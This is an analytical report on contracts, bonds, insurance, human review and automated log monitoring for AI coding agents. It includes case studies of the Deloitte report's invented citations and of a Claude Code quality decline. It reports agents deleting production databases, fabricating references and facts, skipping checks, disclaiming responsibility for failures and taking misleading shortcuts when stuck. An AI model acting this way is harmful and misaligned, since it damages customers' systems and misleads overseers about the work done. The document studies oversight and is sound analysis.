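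Consider one extra dollar of stake. A seller that cheats now loses that dollar. A seller that stays honest keeps it locked up and gives up a return of a dollars in every period. If a dollar in the next period is worth β dollars today, all those lost returns are worth a/(1 − β) today. For an established seller, the extra dollar therefore makes honesty relatively more attractive when

a < 1 − β.

With β at 0.95, the threshold cost of locking up a dollar is 5 cents per period. If the cost is 2.5 cents, staying honest costs the seller 50 cents in lost returns for each dollar that cheating would forfeit, so the stake deters cheating. At 7.5 cents, staying honest costs $1.50 per dollar, and a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat, but only for sellers with a lot of business, because a stake also reduces what a cheat can earn after starting again.

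The extra temptation doesn't make any honest seller cheat in the simplest version of the model, where reputations change very slowly. That result assumes that locked capital always costs less than the honest fee brings in. Gatta and colleagues suggest keeping the cost down by paying a return on the stake or accepting assets with few other uses.

For the invoicing firm, how long the deposit is held matters most. If the reseller could earn 10% a year elsewhere, locking up $30 for a month costs it 25 cents, much less than the saving on inspections. Locking it up for a year, long enough for the year-end tax rule to apply, costs $3. That is as much as the reseller saves by cutting effort, and it would presumably pass the cost on to the firm in its price. One deposit covering many patches would be cheaper, if few of them fail together.

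Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger stake can lower honest sellers' effort and never raises it. Locking up capital makes each additional customer less profitable, so sellers gain less from building a good reputation. In their model, sellers forfeit the stake if they steal customers' money, but not if they do poor work. A bond meant to prevent low effort has to depend on a quality check, or it may make the work slightly worse.

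A good reputation doesn't always keep a seller honest, because it increases both the future fees the seller would lose by cheating and the amount of customers' money it could take. In the paper's baseline figures, a seller can take 70 cents of each dollar entrusted to it or earn a fee of 6 cents per period. If the discount factor β is 0.95, the future fees are worth $1.20 and a better reputation strengthens the case for honesty, but if β is 0.9, they are worth only 60 cents and a better reputation makes cheating more tempting.

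Reputation weakens further when sellers can easily create new identities, because a seller that can quickly attract customers under another name loses little by ruining the first. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a public record but doesn't tie it to a known person or company. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the standard's approach as tiered, with customer ratings for low-stakes tasks and stronger checks for valuable ones, such as having others repeat the work with their own money at stake. Because a registered software company can't change its name as easily, reputation should protect the invoicing firm better than it protects customers of anonymous agents.

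### Claims that a program can settle

Some proposals limit bonds to failures that a program can verify. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes that an agent's operator specify in advance what the agent may touch, how to undo a mistake, what evidence counts and how much the bond will pay. If the agent deletes too many database rows, the system restores what it can from a backup, and the bond then pays for the remaining loss, up to a cap. Claims that need judgment go to arbitration, and the scheme excludes leaked data and irreversible transfers.

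In a synthetic test, this reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. An ordinary central escrow with the same payout rule did equally well, so the scheme's blockchain added no compensation. The blockchain matters only if the parties don't trust whoever would hold the money. A bond of ten times the payout cap covered every claim when up to 8 failures happened together, but not when 16 did. Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish their scheme from *Insured Agents*, a related proposal that they group with systems for payment, identity and trust.

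*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a deposit backs specific promises about an agent's conduct, such as emailing only people on an approved list. The provider's software logs each action and sends the user signed checkpoints, so that nobody can alter the log unnoticed. A user who suspects a violation files a claim with a small bond, and an independent verifier applies the promised rule to the log. The user gets the bond back with the payout if the claim succeeds, and loses it to the provider if the claim fails. A provider that doesn't produce a matching log within three days automatically loses the claim.

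On three sets of test tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, with a false alarm rate of 6.7%. When the agents also recorded permissions and sensitive actions in a structured form, the catch rate rose to 79.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.4%. If the first pair of rates applied to the bug fix, false alarms would cost an honest reseller about 35 cents per patch instead of 60. But these tests measured how well the system detected broken rules, and careless work often breaks none. A reseller could promise that its agent will run the full test suite, and the log would show whether it did, but a rule requiring the agent to think about year-end invoices would be much harder to write.

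In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) allows paid contracts only for tasks whose requirements a program can check. Baxi also makes an agent that delegates work liable for its sub-agent's violations, which gives the delegating agent a reason to choose the sub-agent carefully.

### The Deloitte refund

One well-documented refund came from a human firm that used AI. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report on its website in July 2025.

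Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law there. Rudge had never heard of the book, whose title lay outside Crawford's field, and it turned out not to exist. The report also cited nonexistent research papers and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). Rudge alerted the media, and the Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August. A revised version appeared in early October without the invented material and disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service, in preparing the report.

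Deloitte agreed to return the last instalment of its fee, which CFO Dive puts at just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's original value. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department said the substance of the review had not changed. Senator Barbara Pocock of the Australian Greens wanted the whole fee back.

The refund put part of the loss on Deloitte, which had chosen how to use the AI and how thoroughly to check its output. But a specialist found the problem by chance, after the report was public, while reading a passage about a colleague. A less conspicuous false reference might have gone unnoticed. Even after everyone agreed that there were errors, they disagreed about how much of the work was deficient. The invented references were easy to prove, but they didn't show how carefully Deloitte had done the rest of the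 analysis. Deloitte couldn't start again under a new name, so the publicity may have been a heavier penalty than the refund.

### What providers promise

A reseller that offers refunds will find it hard to recover them from the provider of its model, because standard terms such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's promise no particular quality of output. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes an Anthropic clause disclaiming any warranty of accuracy, availability or reliability. ConductAtlas (2026) also records that OpenAI's Business Terms do not warrant that the services will meet a customer's requirements. OpenAI's *Service Terms* disclaim any warranty that features still in testing will be uninterrupted or free of errors. ConductAtlas has found similar disclaimers on 292 platforms, so AI companies are not unusual in this respect.

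A customer with enough leverage might negotiate a guarantee of availability, but this would do little about low effort, because a service that answers every request with half the usual reasoning still counts as available.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues report that OpenAI's terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's of June 2025 also cap liability at twelve months' fees, with some exceptions. After a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database in 2025, Replit's chief executive promised a refund as a goodwill gesture. Anthropic's reset of usage limits after the Claude Code faults was also a goodwill gesture.

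Some resellers pass the burden on to the customer. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* quotes software contracts that bind the customer to Anthropic's commercial terms and warn against relying on factual statements in outputs without checking them. If the invoicing firm insists on a bond instead, the reseller will also pay for faults that began with the provider. The reseller can respond by testing the model regularly or changing supplier, but the provider that could have prevented the fault risks little more than losing a customer.

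### What insurers cover

Insurance could let a small reseller promise more than it can afford to deposit. A bad patch would probably fall under technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes as a type that might apply when a service involving AI fails. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, and many insurers are now excluding AI from it.

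In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, published exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes exclusions in other policies that matter more for delegated work. Philadelphia Insurance has drafted an exclusion for technology errors-and-omissions insurance that removes coverage for content created for a third party with generative AI, which could well include a coding agent's patch. Hamilton Select's exclusion for professional liability applies to claims involving any use of generative AI by the insured, which might include claims against a firm in Deloitte's position. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion extends to the use of AI by anyone.

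These exclusions don't apply to every policy. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that the standard exclusion is optional and that many existing policies still cover losses involving AI. Some insurers also sell cover specifically for AI, such as Munich Re, which insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Cyber insurers have begun to add AI to their policies, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for attacks by intruders, so they might not pay at all when an agent causes the damage using valid credentials, as a coding agent did in April 2026 when it deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS. Insurers also worry about one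 fault affecting many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error. A reseller that backs all its patches with one bond would face the same problem if a change like the Claude Code bug, which degraded output for many users at once, happened again.

Insurance can also remove the deterrent. If an insurer pays the $30 bond whenever the reseller forfeits it, the reseller again has only its $8 fee at stake, and the firm must again inspect 75% of patches. The insurer can restore some of the incentive by leaving part of each loss with the reseller or raising the premium after a claim. It may also audit the agent before selling a policy. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often simulate an AI system's work to estimate how likely errors are. An insurer that covers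 many resellers can spread the cost of these tests, but a test before the policy starts cannot show how much effort the reseller will buy on a later job.

### Someone still has to recognise poor work

A bond pays out only when someone can show that the work was deficient, which critics regard as its main weakness. Suppose the firm's engineers reject 20% of the bad patches they inspect and 10% of the good ones. With $38 at stake, the firm would have to inspect 79% of patches to remove the reseller's gain from cutting effort. An honest reseller would then expect to lose $3 per patch to false alarms, as much as it could save by cutting effort. A larger bond would let the firm inspect fewer patches, but the honest reseller would still expect to lose $3 on each one it supplied.

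Supporters can reply that the firm doesn't have to recognise low effort when the patch arrives. Wrong invoices eventually lead to complaints or a tax audit, so if the bond lasts until then, the firm can rely on these to reveal many of the faults. Meanwhile, the reseller has a reason to prevent faults that the firm would not know how to look for. The reply is stronger if the reseller bears the burden of proof, because the reseller already holds the work record. A rule that counts a missing log against the reseller, as in the scheme of Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, also gives it a reason to keep good evidence.

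The rules also have to discourage customers from rejecting sound work. A firm that receives $38 whenever it rejects a patch could profit from doing so, which would raise the false alarm rate. A neutral evaluator or a deposit from the claimant reduces that incentive, though both add costs that are hard to justify for an $8 job. Bonds therefore seem best suited to larger contracts, or to many small jobs under one agreement, where customers discover failures within a reasonable time. They offer much less protection when an agent skips half the files for a due diligence report, because if the deal goes well anyway, nobody has reason to check the work and the seller gets its deposit back.

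## Continuous human review

A bond pays the firm only after someone finds a fault. Continuous human review can prevent the loss, because a person checks the work before it takes effect. If the invoicing firm's engineer sees that a patch rounds tax in the wrong place, she can have it corrected without proving that anyone put in too little effort. Review works even if the reseller has nothing to lose and the model doesn't respond to penalties.

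Such a reviewer is useful partly because a contract can't specify every quality the firm wants. The firm may want code that will be easy to change when it adds a second currency next year, or it may have one large customer with unusual invoices. It could list such needs in advance, but it will probably notice many of them only when a patch ignores them. An engineer who knows the business can recognise these problems even if no one has defined them beforehand.

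A refund also can't undo some harm. If the agent deletes customer records, neither the $8 fee nor a $30 bond will restore them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person who approved only the irreversible actions would review about one action in 125.

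A reviewer can also correct an agent's mistakes early. Suppose that in the second of ten steps the agent wrongly decides to round tax on each line of an invoice instead of on the total. An engineer who is watching can fix this with one sentence, while one who sees only the finished patch has to reject it and have the work redone. Of the interruptions to Claude Code that Anthropic sampled, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Penalties would not have prevented many of these problems, because the agent lacked information, not effort. The choice of reviewer also matters. In other research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that people who knew the subject recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings.

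### What the reviewer sees

When a person approves each action, the agent pauses before every command or file change. This helps the reviewer stop an unwanted deletion, but it is a poor way to detect low effort, which consists mostly of things the agent doesn't do. For example, an agent that skips the test suite never asks permission to run it. Because the reviewer sees only one proposed step at a time, they can also miss that a series of harmless steps adds up to a patch for the wrong problem.

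A person who reviews each finished output can see the whole patch and the agent's report, and can run more tests. But they won't see that the agent skipped a file or a case unless the omission causes a visible fault. In due diligence, an agent that has opened three of forty contracts can write a report as fluent as one based on all forty. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing outputs alone will not reliably catch agents' errors. One remedy they recommend is batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. An engineer reviewing a new rounding rule, for example, would see it next to any test the agent had altered to fit it.

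A supervisor with the power to interrupt watches the agent work and can step in when something goes wrong, such as when the agent is about to finish without running any tests. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that the visible reasoning may not reflect what led to an action. If the provider had reduced the model's reasoning without saying so, the supervisor might notice only that the agent worked quickly.

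With scheduled checkpoints, the agent stops for review at agreed moments, such as after drafting a plan and before release. The reviewer sees the state of the work and can demand evidence of what the agent has done since the last checkpoint. Low effort between checkpoints can stay hidden if the result looks complete, and nobody reviews what the agent does after the final checkpoint. If the agent or whoever runs it knows what the reviewer will look at, they can also concentrate effort there.

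None of these arrangements is much use against model substitution, because a weaker model can also propose sensible commands and write a plausible patch.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Claude Code originally required user approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

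Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. The high approval rate for permission requests doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of these requests concern routine commands. Plans probably contain more to disagree with. Users are also likely to have an opinion about a plan, whereas a request to run one more command mainly delays the result.

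A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62% of users had at some point chosen that mode or turned off prompts about shell commands.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

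Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but have moved from approving steps to watching and intervening. This is plausible, but the figures allow other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions are presumably those the tool has served well. An interruption also shows only that someone was paying attention at that moment, so it is little evidence of whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

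The reasons for interrupting suggest that people seldom notice missing effort. The most common reason after corrections and missing context was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In other cases, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some corrections may have been about skipped checks, but these were not a separate category.

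Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses bring the reviewer in at useful moments, but they depend on the model recognising its own uncertainty, so an agent that has overlooked the year-end tax rule would have no reason to ask about it.

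Among agents built by outside developers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed apparent human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Review therefore seems to be less common on jobs where the customer has the most difficulty judging the result. According to Anthropic, this is because approving every step becomes harder as the number of steps grows.

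Less intervention doesn't always mean worse work. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and gains when customers let it run for longer, but its approval figures support the argument.

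In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on several plans, replacing the prompts, after an experiment in which the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The company still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it would not flag a patch just because nobody had tested it properly.

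### When approval becomes routine

Mitchell and colleagues object that constant review tires the reviewer. People who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Over time, they may also lose the skills that review requires. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators get less practice at handling failures as the system does more by itself. An engineer who has not written tax code for two years will find it harder to spot errors in the agent's tax code.

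Routine approval also weakens deterrence. In the earlier example with a $20 penalty, each inspection made the expected penalty $10 higher for a bad patch than for a good one. If the engineer gets tired and rejects only 15% of bad patches and 3% of good ones, that difference falls to (0.15 − 0.03) × $20 = $2.40. The reseller then comes out ahead by cutting effort to save $3, even though the engineer inspects every patch.

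The habit could affect the models too. Developers often use customers' approvals to evaluate agents or train new ones. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and confident, training on their decisions may favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but have not measured it. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from self-reports, other kinds of automation and studies of chatbots, so it is uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills.

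They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent needs someone to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that some adaptation occurs, but it doesn't show whether those users have become better at recognising poor work.

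One of their remedies is to make reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Another is to ask them a short question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption the approval rests on. The invoicing firm's engineer might write down which invoices the patch should change before opening it, and would then be more likely to notice if it changed others.

It probably matters whether reviewers give their reasons before or after reading the agent's explanation, because those who read it first may just copy it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial in which 50 analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions, and 77% of them repeated its arguments when asked to justify their choices.

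The main drawback is the time it takes. An engineer who handles 100 prompts a day and spends 30 seconds writing a reason for each would spend 50 minutes on reasons. Limiting them to the five most consequential decisions would reduce that to two and a half minutes, but someone has to identify those five. Writing reasons could also become as automatic as clicking. Users may dislike the extra work too, as Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that leave them more reliant on AI.

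To detect this, an employer could track whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors in the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance, that an employer could use them to judge staff performance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. These raise the cost of review again, because the firm pays for hours when nobody is checking patches.

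### One review partway through

A firm that wants to avoid routine approvals might hold one serious review during a job. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this with judging the work only at the end. Its model is intended for employees but also fits a reseller whose pay is capped.

In the model, output is the sum of effort and random noise. The principal cannot pay more than a fixed cap and cannot take money from the agent. If the cap is high enough, the principal does best to judge the whole job at the end. If the cap is low, waiting causes a problem because the effort required grows faster than the evidence of it. A job twice as long takes twice as much effort to do properly, but careful work becomes only about 1.4 times as easy to distinguish from careless work.

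A simplified version shows how a review helps. Suppose a job has two halves, and doing each half properly costs the reseller $2 more than cutting corners. Each half turns out well with probability 0.7 if done properly and 0.3 if not. The firm can pay at most $9 in total.

- **Judgment at the end.** The firm pays $9 if both halves turn out well. A reseller that works properly throughout expects 0.49 × $9 − $4 = $0.41. One that cuts corners throughout expects 0.09 × $9 = $0.81, so it cuts corners. Changing what the firm pays for each result doesn't help unless the firm can pay at least $10.
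- **Review after the first half.** If the first half is poor, the firm ends the job and pays nothing. If it is good, the reseller continues and receives $9 for a good second half or $3.50 for a poor one. The second half is then worth $5.35 to a reseller that does it properly and $5.15 to one that does not. Doing the first half properly raises the chance of reaching the second by 0.4, which is worth $2.14 and costs $2. The reseller therefore does both halves properly.

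The review works because the second half of the job is a reward for the first. However, a reseller that worked properly still loses the job three times in ten, which leaves the firm with half a patch.

Cetemen and colleagues find that the best policy assigns each possible review result one of at most four consequences. From worst to best, the agent is dismissed without pay, continues under a demanding final standard, continues under an easier one, or is immediately paid the full cap with no further work. The last applies only when money is so limited that relief from work is the best reward left.

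A later review provides more evidence but leaves less future work to offer as a reward. A review very close to the start does more harm than good because it reveals almost nothing about effort. When the cap is tight, a review shortly before the end is better than none.

The model leaves out the cost of the review itself, and including it would favour waiting. It also assumes that the quality of the first half doesn't affect how hard the second half is. In practice, an early mistake about where to round tax would spoil everything built on it, so the firm might want to review the plan sooner than incentives alone would suggest. An AI model also has no career to protect, but the prospect of continuing the job can motivate the reseller, which keeps the fee.

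### How many agents one person can oversee

A reviewer's time limits how many agents a firm can use. An engineer who reviews patches for six hours a day, at ten minutes each, can review 36, which is enough for six agents that each finish six patches a day. With twelve agents, the engineer must either spend only five minutes on each patch or leave half of them unread.

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) analyzes team size in theory. A system designer chooses the number of agents and their rewards, and each agent then decides how many resources to spend on the task, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. Ray proves that the best team size depends on conditions such as uncertainty, the cost of resources and how well the team coordinates, but that the best rewards stay the same. When conditions change, the designer should therefore adjust the number of agents rather than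 their rewards.

This suggests that if a change in tax law makes patches harder to judge, the invoicing firm might change the number of agents it runs before it renegotiates fees and penalties, though it doesn't give a particular number. Applying Ray's model to a human reviewer is a large step, however. Ray considers monitoring by a mechanical system or by a supervisory AI agent, which measures the team's output more accurately the more it spends on monitoring. The supervisor needs incentives of its own, and the model pairs the best supervisors with the best workers. An engineer's attention also declines over the day, and the assumption that AI agents respond to rewards is disputed.

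At the largest scale, people cannot review every action. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Spending five seconds on each of a billion actions would take about 1.4 million hours, the monthly work of more than 8,000 full-time employees. Reading only the 21,000 or so blocked actions, at five minutes each, would take about eleven people, but they would miss most work that was merely careless because the screen would have let it through.

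Some firms already divide the work in this way. At the IT company Cognizant, people must sign off on transactions by some internal agents for legal, regulatory or ethical reasons, according to TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. As trust grows, Cognizant is letting agents decide more on their own and bringing people in for exceptions, which another agent may flag. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) describes a manager agent that checks its helpers' output and returns only with decisions that need a human. One person might then run hundreds of agents, but would depend on the manager agent to detect when a helper had done too little.

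### Responsibility without control

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and intervene in, override, reverse or disregard what the system does. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

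The article does not generally require a person to approve every action, and it would not cover an ordinary fix to invoicing software. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so firms need to check the date in the Act's current text.

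An overseer may formally have these powers and still be unable to use them. David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, has described a double bind in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to do what they think it requires. An engineer who has to approve 40 patches before tonight's release is in this position. The engineer can reject any of them, but has no time to find out which ones deserve it and may be blamed for the delay. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted by TechTarget, says that reviewers need authority to stop the work without being penalised, because otherwise nobody will stop it.

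Article 26 of the Act addresses part of this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues would also exclude reviewers who benefit when the work is approved, and would drop productivity targets that discourage careful review.

A hurried approval can also shift the loss from the reseller to the firm. If the agreement treats the engineer's approval as acceptance, that approval releases the fee from escrow and may end the reseller's liability, even though the reseller knew far more about how the agent had worked. The firm can avoid this by stating in the agreement that approval allows a patch to go live but does not waive claims for faults that a reasonable review would have missed.

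## Automated monitoring of how the agent works

Skipped work is easiest to see in an agent's logs, but an engineer who reads patches all day has no time left for logs. A short program can check the logs of every job immediately and detect, for example, that the coding agent never ran the invoicing tests. Supporters of automated monitoring want software to check all logs and outputs, and to call in a person only when it flags a problem.

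Suppose the firm receives 1,000 patches a month, of which 100 are bad. Its engineer still catches 60% of the bad patches he inspects and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, and each inspection costs $10. Inspecting every patch costs $10,000 and finds 60 bad ones. Now suppose a program first checks each work record and flags 80% of the bad patches and 15% of the good ones. The engineer inspects only those 215 patches, for $2,150, and finds 48 bad ones. The firm misses 12 that a full inspection would have found, but it pays about $45 for each bad patch it finds instead of $167. The engineer also wrongly rejects about 14 good patches instead of 90.

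Software can also compare this month's jobs with last month's. If a change at the provider causes five more bad patches in every hundred, an engineer who reads them one at a time will probably blame each on bad luck. Some work isn't read by anyone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who found that drops in quality were obvious in interactive work but went unnoticed in automated pipelines until three tasks later.

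When its own staff use GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI already monitors the complete work records, including the models' reasoning, for misaligned behavior. A program that reads every record for that purpose could also count skipped tests.

### Files read before each edit

In the spring of 2026, two engineers tried to measure a coding agent's effort from its logs. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, and her collaborator Ben Vanik used Claude Code for systems programming, sometimes running dozens of sessions at once. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo complained on Claude Code's public issue tracker on April 2 that the February updates had made it unusable for complex engineering. Claude wrote the complaint's analysis using data from Vanik's logs, and Vanik also published it as *Extended Thinking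 Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The analysis covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command). Reviewing those calls by hand, at five seconds each, would have taken about 326 hours.

The main measure, the number of files the agent read per edit, fell from 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 to 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The agent also rewrote whole files, instead of changing a few lines, about twice as often. The user interrupted the agent 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls, up from 0.9.

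A low ratio of reading to editing is a sensible warning sign. An agent that edits a rounding function without opening the code that calls it may fix one invoice and break another. But the ratio also depends on the job, since correcting twenty labels takes many edits and little reading. Some edits may also have looked careless only because a sub-agent had done the reading in another session. About a quarter of the requests in March came from sub-agents.

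Vanik's workload had also changed. The analysis's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one. Early in March, Vanik went from running at most three sessions at once to ten or more, on many more projects.

The analysis also contains errors. It counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes much of this 80-fold rise to wasted retries. But Vanik typed 5,608 prompts in February, and each prompt needs at least one request, so the February count must be incomplete. If reducing reasoning to save money really caused that many retries, it would cost a provider with flat-rate subscriptions more than it saved, but these figures can't establish that.

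### A rule against stopping early

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run a customer's own programs, called hooks, at set points in a session, including the end of the agent's turn. Vanik wrote a hook that searches the agent's last message for about 50 phrases that suggest it is giving up, such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue". If the hook finds one, it blocks the agent from stopping and sends it an instruction to carry on. It does this only once per turn to avoid a loop.

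The hook triggered 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, or about ten times a day, and never before that date. The most common triggers were phrases that denied responsibility for a failure, such as "not caused by my changes". Requests for permission to continue were the second most common.

The jump from zero looks more dramatic than it is. Vanik wrote the hook because of the decline and added each phrase after an incident, so it was bound to fit the agent's behavior in March better than in January. More sessions also meant more chances to trigger it. The analysis's five categories also add up to 149 triggers, while its daily counts add up to 176.

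Rules like this take little effort to run and, unlike a refund or final inspection, act before the customer receives the work. But they also raise false alarms. "Existing bug" is on Vanik's list, so an agent that reported fixing the existing bug in the rounding code would have to go back to work. The hook's message to the agent also includes the claim that every test passed before it started. That may be true of Vanik's projects, but the invoicing firm's code could easily contain older failures. One user in a Hacker News discussion of the complaint had seen Claude identify such failures correctly.

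The phrases "known limitation" and "future work" are a bigger problem, because an honest agent would use them when it couldn't finish. Gui found that models tend to take shortcuts when an honest attempt stalls, so forcing a stuck agent to continue might produce a misleading patch instead of an incomplete one.

### Estimating reasoning that the customer cannot read

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the length of that text is a rough measure of effort. On March 5, the text began to disappear from Vanik's logs, and by March 12 all of it was gone. Each block of reasoning still came with a signature, a long string of characters. As McCanna explains, the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form, and only Anthropic has the key. Longer reasoning produces a longer signature, so a customer can still estimate how much the model wrote.

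The analysis tested this on 7,146 blocks whose text and signature were both in the logs. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, so signature length accounted for about 94% of the variation in reasoning length. The estimated median reasoning length fell from about 2,200 characters at the start of February to 720 late in the month and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after the logs stopped including any reasoning text.

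The analysis links the decline in quality to the hiding of the text because complaints began just as the hidden share passed half. But its own estimates suggest an earlier cause, since most of the fall came before March 5 and the median rose slightly afterwards.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only what was displayed, and that a model analyzing saved logs may not account for reasoning missing from them. This is a fair objection to measures that rely on readable reasoning, but the signature estimate does not rely on it. Cherny attributed the earlier fall to two other changes. On February 9, Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, switched from a fixed reasoning budget to adaptive thinking, a setting in which the model determines how long to reason on each turn. In early March, the company lowered the default effort to medium.

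Vanik replied on Hacker News that the decline persisted at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. Laurenzo reported that it persisted with every combination of effort settings they had tried.

Cherny later read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had requested high effort throughout. The agent had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as the version number of a payment service's API, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off. The user did, but soon reported similar failures. Five transcripts are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that a provider could usefully flag any turn on which the model states a checkable fact without reasoning first.

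### Three changes at Anthropic

In an explanation published on April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products, the first made about seven weeks earlier. The underlying models had not changed.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits and lower token use, for slightly lower intelligence | Users preferred the higher setting |
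| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper and faster resumption | A bug cleared reasoning again on every later turn |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Fewer output tokens | The quality of the code fell |

Only the first was a deliberate reduction in effort. The bug was a programming mistake. Anthropic intentionally instructed the agent to use at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in its final answer, but did not expect this to harm the code.

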